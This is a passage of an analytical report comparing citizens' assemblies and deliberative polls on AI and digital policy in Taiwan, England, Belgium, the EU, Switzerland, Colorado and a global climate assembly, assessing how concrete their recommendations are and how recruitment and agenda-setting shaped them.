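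Identity checks on advertisers seem to have come from the ministry. In *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, a presentation to the legislature, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs included a plan to require verified digital signatures on online investment advertisements. The presentation's figures run to the end of January 2024, so the plan probably predates the assembly. The journalist 劉 (2024) noted that Google had been verifying financial advertisers in Taiwan since 2022. None of the 17 proposals covered such checks. The groups' closest idea was an anonymous digital ID for every user, whether they place advertisements or see them.

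The assembly's results match the cabinet's draft most closely on disclosure. The draft required a clear notice in advertisements that contain a deepfake or AI-generated image of a person. In the assembly, 90% of participants wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content, and 88% wanted platforms to detect and label it themselves. But the organisers had written both proposals, and 92% already supported the first before the discussion began. There is no evidence that the participants came up with the idea of disclosure. The ministry claims only that the results "correspond" to the draft.

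Deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, according to official figures cited by Tang. A fall of that size would be evidence for the law and its enforcement rather than for the assembly. Enforcement has needed further effort. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports that a later minister, Huang Yen-nan, planned to penalise Meta for failing to verify advertisers on Facebook.

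One proposal rated by Taiwan's national sample would make the government suspend an AI system that breaks information integrity standards until the system has passed a review and its operator has corrected the fault. It scores four for specificity by the author's count, as high as the best principle in the Liverpool charter. But experts and officials supplied the detail before the participants arrived. The ministry's summary of what the groups themselves had said lists wishes such as "clear evaluation mechanisms", which score zero. The case therefore shows that a national sample can judge specific proposals, but not whether it would write them. There is also only weak evidence that residents' knowledge of local streets and services makes local panels more specific, since most of the Camden and Liverpool principles are general.

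### England: a panel nobody had to answer

The People's Panel on AI met in the first week of November 2023, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data organised it, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, and the Sortition Foundation chose the members at random (HVM, *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all*, 2023). The government did not commission it. HVM, the company that ran the discussions, announced 12 members, and the organisers thanked 11 by name at the end. The members came from across England, so calling it a UK panel slightly overstates its reach.

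After four days of talks and discussion, the panel's members made seven recommendations, which *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists in full. They wanted a global governing body for AI, a British system of governance with citizens at its centre, and training for workers, perhaps paid for by a fund that employers contribute to. The most concrete idea was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, whose contents could be shared openly when something goes wrong. It scores three because it specifies what should happen, when, and a way to check. The members did not say who would install the recorder or decide that something had gone wrong.

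People from techUK, the technology industry's trade body, and from Google, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute responded at the closing event. Antony Walker of techUK called the panel the most important event he had attended that week. No organisation had to accept a recommendation or explain why it rejected one. The panel's members also asked for it to continue, since citizens already make serious decisions on juries.

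Ireland had not convened a citizens' assembly on AI by June 2026. A parliamentary committee then recommended one on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government agrees, the breadth of the assembly's topic may be a problem.

### What made some national results specific

The same 60 people wrote all nine of the Belgian panel's messages, so those on deepfakes and the economy can be compared with the level and organisers held constant. On deepfakes, the panel disagreed with an existing law and specified which classification it wanted to change. The economy was a huge subject on which members felt poorly informed. They acknowledged that they had not reached a finished vision and proposed another panel.

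Taiwan's proposals were specific for a similar reason. They concerned large platforms and one kind of harm, and the organisers had prepared options with arguments for and against each. The English members had to cover the full range of subjects at a summit in less than a week.

A ministry that is ready to act makes a panel's recommendations more likely to be used, but not more precise. Taiwan's ministry had an anti-fraud programme, legislators demanding results and a cabinet bill on the way, so it could immediately use the panel's support for fines and labels. The Belgian foreign ministry had a six-month presidency and an AI Act that was already settled, so even a perfectly drafted rule on deepfakes would have had to wait for the next revision.

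Of these conditions, only the power to legislate is unique to a nation. A town council could not have fined Google, but it could ask a narrow question, offer residents drafted options and have a budget ready for the one they preferred.

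## What have transnational panels recommended?

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has convened panels of about 150 randomly chosen people from all 27 member states. A recommendation from its 2023 panel on virtual worlds scores five out of five for concreteness, higher than any recommendation from the local or national panels. The Global Assembly on climate drew its members from the whole world and produced a declaration of seven sentences. Campaigners for a global panel on AI often cite that assembly as a model.

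### Twenty-seven countries on virtual worlds

Virtual worlds, or the metaverse, are three-dimensional online environments where people can meet, work and play. The polling company Kantar Public found most members of the European Commission's panel on virtual worlds by dialling random telephone numbers. On average, 4.46% of people accepted, according to the Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023). The organisers invited 150 people, and 140 attended at least one of the three weekends. They reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, roughly three times that group's share of the EU's population. People with primary schooling or less were meant to have 32 places but took up only 24 at the first session and 22 at the last.

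Members met in Brussels in February and April 2023 and online in March. European panels work in all 24 official EU languages, according to EPTA's *Citizens' Panel on Preparedness*. For the online weekend, the organisers used a virtual world where members' avatars gathered outside a building meant to resemble the Commission's headquarters. Missions Publiques' *Here’s what happened when 150 citizens deliberated on and in the Metaverse* describes 150 avatars, though the Commission counted 135 people at that session.

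The Commission asked the panel what vision, principles and actions should guide "desirable and fair virtual worlds". DG Connect, the Commission's digital department, was preparing a policy on the subject while it sat on the panel's steering committee and supplied one of the experts who advised members. Members submitted more than 150 written questions, and in the last session experts spoke briefly to each of the 12 working groups before the groups wrote their final text.

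The groups produced 23 recommendations, which the European Commission's *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds* (2023) prints in full. Nearly all have a short statement of what the members want, followed by sections on who should act and how. The table gives one score for the statement alone and another for the statement with those two sections. The author assigned both scores, without a second reader. A recommendation gets the "check" point if it gives somebody a way to notice a failure, such as an audit, a compulsory certificate or interim targets. The last column shows the members' average support on a scale from 1 to 6.

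| No. | Recommendation, shortened | Statement alone | Parts stated in full text | Full score | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapt labour law to virtual worlds and limit market access for countries that ignore EU labour law | 1 | Who, when, what | 3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | EU-funded training for work in virtual worlds | 2 | Who, what | 2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | Review EU guidelines at least every two years | 1 | Who, when, what, check | 4 | 4.8 |
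| 4 | European co-financing for virtual worlds | 2 | Who, what | 2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | Regular forums of companies, researchers, users and officials | 1 | Who, what | 2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | An EU body to certify and audit virtual worlds and users | 3 | Who, what, check | 3 | 4.8 |
| 7 | A "door" that shows how a platform uses data before people enter | 1 | Who, when, what | 3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | An international police force for virtual worlds | 2 | Who, when, what | 3 | 4.8 |
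| 9 | AI to support the police in virtual worlds | 1 | Who, what | 2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | Teacher training, with an EU certificate | 1 | Who, what, check | 3 | 5.5 |
| 11 | Free information on digital tools for all citizens | 2 | Who, what | 2 | 5.3 |
| 12 | Oblige makers to produce repairable, recyclable equipment | 2 | Who, what, check | 3 | 4.8 |
| 13 | Penalties and rewards for companies' environmental impact | 2 | Who, what, check | 3 | 4.8 |
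| 14 | A research programme on health effects | 2 | Who, what, check | 3 | 5.3 |
| 15 | Indicators of effects on health, society and the environment | 1 | Who, what, check | 3 | 5.0 |
| 16 | Guidelines on how to be a digital citizen | 1 | Who, what | 2 | 5.1 |
| 17 | Clear terms on data security and transparency | 2 | Who, when, what | 3 | 5.3 |
| 18 | Internet access for all by 2031 | 1 | Who, when, what, check | 4 | 5.3 |
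| 19 | Rules on when people may stay anonymous | 4 | All five | 5 | 5.4 |
| 20 | Access to virtual worlds for everyone | 0 | Who, what | 2 | 4.9 |
| 21 | Legal protection, with priority for vulnerable groups | 1 | Who, what | 2 | 4.9 |
| 22 | Safety labels for applications | 2 | Who, when, what | 3 | 5.2 |
| 23 | The EU as a strong player and pioneer | 1 | Who | 1 | 5.0 |

The transnational panel's full recommendations average 2.7 for concreteness, compared with 1.7 for the Swiss proposals and 1.3 for the Belgian messages. Much of the difference seems to come from a template that asked the panel's members who should act and how. Without the supporting sections, the panel's short statements average 1.6, about the same as the Swiss proposals, which had no such sections. All 23 full texts name somebody who must act, pay or check, while 13 of the short statements do.

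The same members also agreed on eight values and principles for virtual worlds, which are as general as anything from Camden. One is that people should set up and use virtual worlds in an environmentally friendly way, which scores zero. The same panel produced both sets, so its geographic level can't explain why its principles were vaguer than its recommendations.

The Commission's presence probably helped too. Few people picked at random from a telephone list would know that DG Connect exists, but Recommendation 3 names it as the body that should review EU guidelines, in five steps that end with a vote in the European Parliament.

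The small groups also made it easier to agree on details. Each group had about 11 people by the end, and the whole panel then rated the results without having to agree on the wording. One group could simply choose 2031 as the deadline for internet access, though it left open whether the EU or the member states should pay. Working in separate groups also led to some duplication. Two groups proposed certificates for virtual worlds, and two wanted companies to explain their use of data.

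Recommendation 19, the only one with a full score, says people should be able to stay anonymous for leisure, entertainment and research. They would have to identify themselves to transfer money, deal with government services or buy goods with an age limit. Service providers would have to comply, and member states would report breaches. It is also the only recommendation that sets out exceptions, and it was the second most popular. A company could adapt it as a default for a model, so that users would be asked to identify themselves only for the tasks listed as exceptions. The members found it "hard to visualise" how anyone would implement the rule, so a full score doesn't mean that a recommendation is ready to use.

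Only recommendation 9 is mainly about AI, and it had the least support. Members accepted AI as a tool for the police in virtual worlds if an independent European body, such as a constitutional court, set its ethical principles. They compared these principles to a constitution, defined through a democratic process and free from direct influence by any party or person in power. This is close to a request for a behaviour specification that the AI's maker could not rewrite at will. Almost the only content the members drafted for it was a warning that AI must not influence people's behaviour. The low support may reflect unease about automated policing more than about the constitution.

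### What the Commission did with the results

The Commission published its policy on virtual worlds on 11 July 2023, eleven weeks after the panel's last session. It said its new actions addressed five of the panel's 23 recommendations: those on co-financing, forums, teacher training, health research and the EU as a pioneer. These five average 2.2 for concreteness, compared with 2.9 for the other 18. The recommendation on the EU as a pioneer is the vaguest of the 23, and the Commission could probably claim to address it with any policy on virtual worlds.

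One reason is that the Commission had planned a policy without legislation. It could use such a policy to announce research or training, but not to impose repair standards on manufacturers or create a police force. It also said that it was already developing the idea behind the anonymity rule in separate work on digital identity, and that recent EU laws reflected many of the safeguards members wanted.

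The European Commission's response was fuller than the official answers the Belgian and English panels got, but it is weak evidence of influence. The Commission matched its own actions to the recommendations and did not identify any action it had added or changed because of the panel.

### Democratic resilience in 2026

The Commission's panel on democratic resilience finished on 22 November 2026, also with 23 recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026) describes how the members were recruited, this time door to door. The Sortition Foundation and local partners visited 150 randomly selected locations across the EU between 22 May and 7 June, then drew the members by lottery from the people who were interested. The members met in Brussels in September and November, and online in October. The organisers planned for the entire panel to vote on the final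 text, according to Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*.

AI was a small part of the panel's subject. In the first session, members settled on four priorities: civic education, the gap between citizens and institutions, information and technology, and social cohesion. AI came under information and technology, together with media literacy, independent media and Europe's control over its own digital systems. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI, safe social media platforms and information integrity among the main topics discussed.

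The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) summarizes the recommendations on information and technology as reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. They score zero at that level of summary. "Safer online spaces" could mean an age check, a fine for platforms or a change to the algorithm that picks what users see, and only the algorithm change would be a rule for how a system behaves. The European Commission calls all 23 recommendations concrete. Its vice-president for technology and democracy, Henna Virkkunen, looked forward to "concrete recommendations" in the Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel to deliver recommendations for strengthening EU democracy*, published three days before members finished them.

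The Commission has promised that the recommendations will directly inform its work on democracy. That work builds on the European Democracy Shield, a set of plans it presented in November 2025, ten months before the panel first met. The panel's members could therefore only add to existing plans, whereas the virtual worlds panel reported before the policy it was meant to inform.

### Seven sentences for the whole world

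The Global Assembly on climate had no world electoral roll or telephone list to recruit from, so its organisers chose places on a map at random, weighted by population. Local organisations recruited candidates in each place, and a second lottery picked 100 members. The members met online around the time of the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, and the local organisations helped them connect and follow the discussion. Davies, in *Brussels workshop exploring options for global citizens assembly on AI*, describes the method as live conversation across borders, with interpretation, in search of a shared position.

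Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, criticize the resulting declaration for consisting of seven high-level, one-sentence statements. They add that it is hard to point to any concrete impact beyond a possibly worthwhile experience for the members. One statement they quote begins "The Paris Agreement is humanity's best chance; it must be affirmed and enforced". It then assigns this task to all governments and people and calls for rigorous monitoring together with citizens.

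That sentence scores three on the five-point count, as much as the best Swiss proposals, because it names who should act, what they should do and a form of checking. But the actor is everyone on Earth, so no particular government has failed if nothing happens. The critics are right about this sentence, and its score is too high.

Verhulst and Chwalisz think global exercises often yield recommendations too broad to implement, and they point out that no public authority at that level can enforce anything. The missing authority probably explains some of the vagueness, since a panel can't assign a review to the right department, as the EU members did, if no department exists. The subject must have contributed too, because the climate affects every part of the economy. And a declaration in the name of the world's people has to be acceptable to all the members, whereas a list of separate recommendations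 lets each small group be specific.

Language is a less convincing explanation. The EU panel worked in 24 languages and still produced a deadline, a list of exceptions and a colour scheme for its data doors. The Global Assembly may well have lost some detail through interpretation, but interpretation doesn't force a panel to write in slogans. The Belgian panel, whose members came from a single country, also kept its main messages general after its organisers had suggested a vision.

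Davies borrows the term "docking" from the assembly's independent evaluators, who used it for the way a deliberation connects to other decision processes. On this view, part of the Global Assembly's problem lay outside the assembly, because nobody at the climate talks had the job of receiving its declaration and replying. A more precise text would not have changed that. In the EU, the Commission had that job because it had convened the panel and was about to publish a policy.

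Verhulst and Chwalisz suggest EU-wide assemblies on AI as one option, since the EU makes binding law, so they do not object to all large panels. Their objection also concerns public authorities rather than AI companies. An AI company can change how its model behaves in almost every country at once, so a global panel on model behaviour could address its recommendations to the company, provided the company agreed to answer. Results from two of the four examples at Davies's workshop already went to companies. Meta's forum informed its product teams, and Anthropic's exercise contributed to the training of a model.

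### Many local meetings with one guide

A global exercise can also let people take part where they live. *We, the Internet* held separate dialogues in different places. Davies says these shared some elements, while organisers adapted others locally. The dialogues were meant to generate shared evidence and local action, and their results went to an international forum of governments, companies and civil society.

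Organisers can combine answers to the common questions across countries, but they can't combine the local additions in the same way. A meeting in a town with poor internet access might spend its time on the cost of data, a discussion with no equivalent in a city where everyone is online. The global findings can keep such differences only if the organisers report each place separately. Pooling the sample hides differences even on the common questions. If 80% of participants in one country and 20% in another want chatbots to alert the police when a user mentions a crime, an average of 50% hides the disagreement between the two countries.

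Local meetings can also give a central panel ideas. More than 500 local events and contributions to an online platform accompanied the 2026 democratic resilience panel. Participants could raise subjects, but the panel's 150 members wrote the recommendations and could ignore local suggestions.

### Plans for a global panel on AI

Plans for a global assembly on AI go back at least to 2024. At the Brussels workshop that May, eight people from civil society groups spent two hours discussing possible designs. They wanted a narrow topic, concrete outputs and public commitments to act on the results. They also suggested giving a permanent citizens' assembly a place in the advisory forum of the European AI Office. This would have created a formal link to a governing institution in Europe, but not to a global one.

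Campaigners are now calling for a "citizens' track", a regular place for public deliberation in international talks on AI. In July 2026, the month of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, they launched a white paper, which Davies introduces in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. They ask leaders to create "docking points" where they would hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations, and ask funders to pay for both community assemblies and deliberation across borders.

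Three weeks after the launch, the campaigners were still asking the UN for practical steps to support a citizens' track at the next Dialogue, which suggests that the first Dialogue had no such track. Since then they have concentrated on local meetings. According to the Citizens' Track on AI website, the campaign spent September designing a toolkit for community assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, Missions Publiques and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and Connected by Data is the interim secretariat. The campaign's next major opportunity is the AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

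## How much depends on who was invited and who wrote the question?

About one in 40 people invited to the Swiss assembly on AI volunteered. A lottery can correct only some of the differences between volunteers and everyone else. Panels that cross borders also have no register covering the whole population, and somebody has to decide how many seats each country gets. The briefing and the wording of the question affect what members write and how specific it is.

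### From 7,000 letters to 40 seats

Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking areas, balanced by age and sex. In a short questionnaire about AI, the organisers also asked each person whether they would like to join the assembly. The EPFL AI Center received 734 replies and filled the 40 seats from the 177 respondents who were interested and free on all four days. In the table, political position runs from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

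| Share of each group | Replied (734) | Willing and available (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0–3) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were more educated than the people who only replied, and fewer of them were on the right. More of them also came from Vaud, EPFL's canton, which was presumably the easiest to travel from.

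To correct for this, the organisers grouped the volunteers by age, sex, education and political position and set a target for each group. They then chose each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the panel as close as possible to all the targets at once. When somebody declined, they drew a replacement in the same way. The effect on education was large. Of the roughly 87 volunteers with a university education, 15 (17%) took part, compared with 25 (28%) of the other 90 or so.

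The lottery did less to correct the political imbalance. It restored some of the right's lost share, but the left's share, which had already risen among the volunteers, rose again. These differences involve few people, though. Only 37 members gave their political position, so the right's 8.1% is three members, and one more would have matched its share among those who replied.

There may be a bigger gap between the 734 people who replied and the roughly 6,300 who didn't. The EPFL AI Center thinks the technical subject may have discouraged people who felt they knew too little about AI. Of those who replied, 87% had used at least one AI tool in the past year. The organisers set no target for experience of AI or attitudes to it, so if few of the volunteers were people who avoid AI, few of the panel members probably were either.

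Two national climate assemblies suggest that a recruitment target for members' attitudes can matter. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, selected members partly by their attitude to climate change. Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) report in *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* that the French climate convention of 2019–2020 didn't, and that its members favoured climate policies more than the French public did.

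Even a perfect lottery leaves a lot to chance in a panel of 40. If the population is evenly split over a tax on AI companies, a randomly drawn panel will have between 14 and 26 supporters about 95% of the time, so two fair draws from the same region could easily produce opposite majorities.

Members also drop out after the draw. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education left more often. Organisers usually keep substitutes ready, but have to choose them before knowing who will leave. Assos and colleagues propose estimating each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies and picking substitutes to match. On data from real assemblies,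 this kept the panels closer to their quotas with fewer substitutes.

### Inviting people across borders

The Swiss organisers could get addresses from a federal office, while the European Commission relied on 27 national recruitment agencies for the EU panel on virtual worlds. Some agencies recruited face to face rather than by telephone, and Luxembourg's members came from an existing online survey panel. By the last weekend, when the groups finished their recommendations, Luxembourg had no members left, Germany had filled 13 of its 19 seats, and Portugal had filled two of its five.

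Recruitment for the 2021 Global Assembly on climate was harder still. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers picked 100 random points on a map, and a local organisation looked for candidates within 200 kilometres of each. These organisations were supposed to avoid anybody their staff knew directly, but many couldn't, because pandemic rules prevented them from knocking on doors and approaching strangers was dangerous in some cities. A recruiter in Latin America said candidates had to be "people who are in your life". The final lottery therefore drew from a pool of 675 people that included recruiters' friends and colleagues, which made the choice of people much less random than the choice of places.

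Languages affect who talks to whom. A single-language assembly normally reshuffles its small groups so that members hear from many others. Pope (2026), in *Do Multilingual Citizens’ Assemblies Work?*, observed an EU panel on fairness between generations that kept the same groups of about a dozen people throughout, so that interpreters needed to cover only three or four languages per group. A German member told Pope it was embarrassing how easily German concerns were heard, since Germans were the largest language group.

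Such panels also cost more. Pope puts an EU panel at about €1.5 million and a recent small assembly in Jersey at about €50,000, a thirtyfold difference. Most of that difference comes from costs other than interpretation, such as members' travel and hotels. A town council can afford a local panel, but few bodies can afford an in-person transnational one, which is one reason the sponsor tends to change with the level.

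Meeting online saves money but requires a reliable connection. Curato and colleagues found that power cuts and poor connections disrupted the Global Assembly, even with the local organisations' help. Translation also varied in quality. Many members treated the sessions as a class, with the facilitator as teacher and the other members as fellow pupils. They learned a lot about the climate but did less to test each other's ideas, which may partly explain why their declaration was so general.

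### How many seats should India have?

Suppose a global panel has 100 seats and shares them out by population. India has 17.8% of the world's people, so it gets about 18 seats. A country of 9 million has about 0.11% of the world's people, or roughly a tenth of a seat. If the organisers draw each seat separately, the country's chance of getting at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0011)^100 ≈ 0.10

The Global Assembly's draw produced roughly this result. India and China got 18 seats each, and only 49 countries got any. Sierra Leone, with 0.10% of the world's people, got a seat, but Switzerland, with about 9 million people, didn't.

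The obvious alternative is to give each of the 193 members of the United Nations one seat. India, with 1.4 billion people, would then have half a per cent of the votes. The choice of panel can reverse a result even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose everyone in India and China wants chatbots to refuse to give medical advice, and 40% of people everywhere else agree. On the population-based panel, the rule gets 36 + (0.4 × 64), or about 62 votes out of 100, and passes. With one seat per country, it gets 2 + (0.4 × 191), or about 78 votes out of 193, which is 41%, and fails.

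Organisers usually choose something in between. The European Commission uses the European Parliament's system, which gives larger countries more seats but fewer per person, with a minimum of two. Germany was due 19 of the 150 seats on the virtual worlds panel, compared with about 28 if seats had been proportional to population. Germany had one seat for every 4.4 million people, and Malta had one for every 270,000. A global assembly on food and climate, which met in early 2026, capped the seats for each country and UN region. According to the Global Citizens’ Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers also required that the 105 members come from at least 60 countries, and gave slightly more seats to countries vulnerable to climate change.

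Neither compromise lets anyone infer national opinion. According to the European Commission's *People-powered Politics*, two people can't match Malta's population on age, sex and education at once, so for small countries the Commission spreads these categories over successive panels. Any single panel has to be a pooled sample.

### Who decides what the panel talks about

Inviting people with different opinions does not guarantee that they will express them. When recruiters for the Global Assembly asked whether climate change was a global crisis, 32 of the 100 people who became members said no. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. They also found no arguments against economic growth as such, although such arguments are common among activists and academics. The same views had been marginal in the meetings of the expert committee that advised on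 the question, the speakers and the briefing. That committee had decided to focus on the next five years, which left little room for proposals to restructure the economy.

Curato and colleagues offer this link as a conjecture. The recruitment question may also be part of the cause, since a person can accept that the climate is changing and still not call it a crisis. But their conjecture fits other research. According to a review in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021), empirical studies have found that a panel's agenda typically reflects the priorities of the body that commissioned it.

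Six committees of the House of Commons asked Climate Assembly UK how the country should meet its target of net zero emissions by 2050. They also listed subjects to drop if time ran short, such as freight and direct industrial emissions. The subject was still too large for everyone to cover, so the organisers split the 108 members at random into three groups. Some recommendations came from only a third of the assembly, and members voted on others they had not helped to develop. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* concludes that this arrangement weakened members' learning, their support for the recommendations and the assembly's effect on parliament and government.

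The French convention was also national and also about climate, so comparing the two holds the level constant. Its members were asked how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice". Demski and colleagues found that expert opinion dominated the British discussions and recommendations, whereas French members developed their measures over repeated rounds. The British assembly made 50 recommendations and the French one 149 measures, and social justice was more prominent in France, in line with the question. The French members also met for much longer. The researchers describe their work as reflective rather than systematic, and four of the five had observed at least one of the assemblies in person. Even so, two national panels on the same subject, held within months of each other, produced very different documents.

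Demski and colleagues cite research on Ireland's citizens' assembly which found that how well expert speakers communicated and how often they mentioned a proposal helped explain which proposals members adopted. They also cite an earlier finding that information can change participants' preferences before deliberation begins. In deliberative polls, the usual comparison with a control group measures the combined effect of the briefing and the discussion, so it would not reveal whether the organisers had written a one-sided briefing.

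In Switzerland, the sponsor, EPFL, was also an interested party. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk on the first day, which covered Swiss AI initiatives, among other topics. The members later named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model, as possible recipients of research funding. In the exit survey, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That rating can't rule out influence the members didn't notice, but they may well have been right. They might also have suggested the funding anyway, since universities were the most trusted institutions in the earlier survey.

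### When panels don't follow the script

Members sometimes go against the organisers. In Taiwan, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell sharply after discussion, although the organisers had put the proposal on the list. The virtual worlds panel asked for an international police force and changes to labour law, even though the Commission was not planning to legislate. The Liverpool evaluators found no undue influence from the sample charters.

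These cases suggest that panels can reject a suggested answer more easily than they can change the topics they are given. Taiwanese participants could give a proposal on algorithms a lower rating, but they could not add to the seventeen proposals on the questionnaire. The fall in support is not clear evidence of resistance, because the briefing contained arguments against each proposal as well as for it.

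Organisers can reduce their influence by saying less, but members may then know too little to be specific. The designers of the EU panel that Pope observed deliberately limited the experts' role so that members could find their own priorities. One expert was surprised that members said so little about the trade-offs in pensions and retirement age, which are hard to avoid in a discussion of fairness between generations. A Portuguese member complained that the panel knew little about existing systems.

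The Swiss assembly had a similar problem with time. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* recommends that the sponsor choose a broad subject and that members narrow it down after some initial learning. The Swiss organisers did much the same, but members then had only one day to write proposals on five large subjects, including the labour market and cybercrime. Taiwan's participants needed only an afternoon because officials and experts had already done the drafting.

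### What changes along with level

The table sets out the panels' designs, with the Global Assembly on climate included for comparison.

| Panel | People sampled | Convener | Addressee | Who set the question | Length | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camden, 2021 | 19 residents | Council | Council | Council | 3 days | 7 principles |
| Liverpool City Region, 2025 | 59 residents | Regional public bodies and a university centre | Bodies that run data and AI projects | Conveners | 4 days, plus an online session | 11 principles |
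| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents | Two universities | Society and policymakers | Conveners chose AI, members chose the issues | 4 days | 19 proposals |
| England, 2023 | 11 or 12 people | Campaign group | Governments and industry, with no duty to answer | Organisers, around the AI summit | 4 days | 7 recommendations |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 people | Foreign ministry | Mainly the EU | Ministry's organisers | 3 weekends | 9 general messages, with further ideas |
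| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 people | Digital ministry | Government and platforms | Organisers, who also drafted the proposals | An afternoon | Ratings of 17 proposals |
| EU, virtual worlds, 2023 | 140 people from 27 countries | European Commission | Mainly the EU and its member states | Commission | 3 weekends, one online | 8 principles and 23 recommendations in a set format |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people from 49 countries | Civil society groups | UN climate conference | Organisers, advised by experts | 68 hours over 11 weeks | A declaration of 7 sentences |

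The convener often changes with the panel's level, from a council to a ministry to the Commission. The addressee usually changes too, but the Swiss panel addressed the federal government and the Belgian panel addressed the EU, each one level above its own. The number of members is a poor guide to level, since the largest panel by far was national.

How long a panel deliberates doesn't explain how concrete its proposals are. Taiwan's poll was the shortest exercise and included some of the most concrete proposals, while the Global Assembly met for 68 hours and wrote one of the most general texts.

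The form of output that organisers asked for is a much better predictor of how concrete the results were. Camden wanted a charter, the Belgian organisers suggested a vision and the Global Assembly set out to write a declaration. All three panels produced general texts, although they were at three different geographic levels. The organisers in Taiwan and Brussels gave members more structure, either finished proposals or a set format, and those panels produced the most concrete results, again at different levels. In both cases a government department was also preparing a policy, so the structure may not be the only reason.

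In a rough comparison using the earlier concreteness scores, the Swiss, Belgian and EU averages differ by at most 0.4 points when the EU panel's supporting sections are left out. Including those sections raises the EU average by 1.1 points, almost three times the largest gap between levels, although the panel's members, sponsor and subject are the same.

Part of the gain arises because a longer text has more chances to earn points, and members could fill in a heading without settling the matter. The first recommendation in *Developing fair and desirable European Virtual Worlds* (European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds, 2023) is to adjust labour law. Under "Who", the members listed people who want access to the European virtual labour market, none of whom can change the law. The comparison also uses only one panel for each level and one person's scores.

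Running panels at several levels within one project could help if the design stayed the same. EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded project on including marginalised people, has planned pilot assemblies at all three levels, but CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes a different design for each. Affected communities helped set the agenda for the local assembly in Colchester. The national one tests ways of recruiting people and choosing content, and the transnational one is only for people affected by housing insecurity. If the three assemblies reach different conclusions, nobody will be able to tell whether the level or the design caused the difference.

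## Do answers differ when several populations get the same questions?

To find out whether geographic level changes what people recommend, organisers have to put the same proposals to samples at different levels. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this in October 2025 with proposals from a Colorado law on AI. The lab has also run forums with Meta in which samples from several countries discussed the same agenda. Most participants in every country wanted a chatbot to tell users what it is doing and to ask their permission. Views differed more between countries on what a chatbot may do without asking.

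### Colorado and the whole country

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll of 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The proposals came from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which had passed but was not yet in force. They covered AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or deploy AI.

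The Act regulated algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, such as whether to offer somebody a job, rather than chatbots. Participants therefore judged what institutions should have to do, not how a model should answer.

Of the AI polls and panels described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of geographic level. The same organiser put the same proposals to a state sample and a national sample in the same month. But Coloradans were discussing the Act as their own state's law, which they may have heard people argue about for some time, while a participant from Ohio was discussing it as an example of what a legislature could pass. That difference could produce a gap between the samples even if level had no effect.

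The project page links to a final report but gives no percentages for either sample. The sample sizes alone limit what the results could show, however. When support is near 50%, chance will keep the gap between two random samples of this size within the following margin about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/52) ≈ 0.15

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only if the gap exceeds about 15 percentage points. If half the national sample supported a rule, about 34 of the 52 Coloradans would have to support it, rather than the expected 26. When support is near 80%, the gap has to exceed only about 12 points.

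It is even harder to tell whether deliberation affected the two samples differently, because the control groups have sampling error too. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.5, the effect of deliberation in Colorado would have to differ from the national effect by about 20 points for us to detect the difference.

Recruiting more Coloradans would have reduced the margin of error, but not below 7 points, because the national sample had only 202 people. To detect a gap of 5 points, the lab would have needed roughly 770 people in each sample.

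A larger poll would still have covered only one state, so a clear gap could reflect something about Coloradans rather than state panels in general.

The law has since changed. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that a 2026 bill, SB 26-189, removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Existing state discrimination law now applies instead, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

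### Four countries on how a chatbot should behave

Unlike the Colorado poll, which compares geographic levels, Meta's forums compare places at the same level. But they asked directly about the behaviour of AI models, which the assemblies in Switzerland, Belgium and Liverpool did not.

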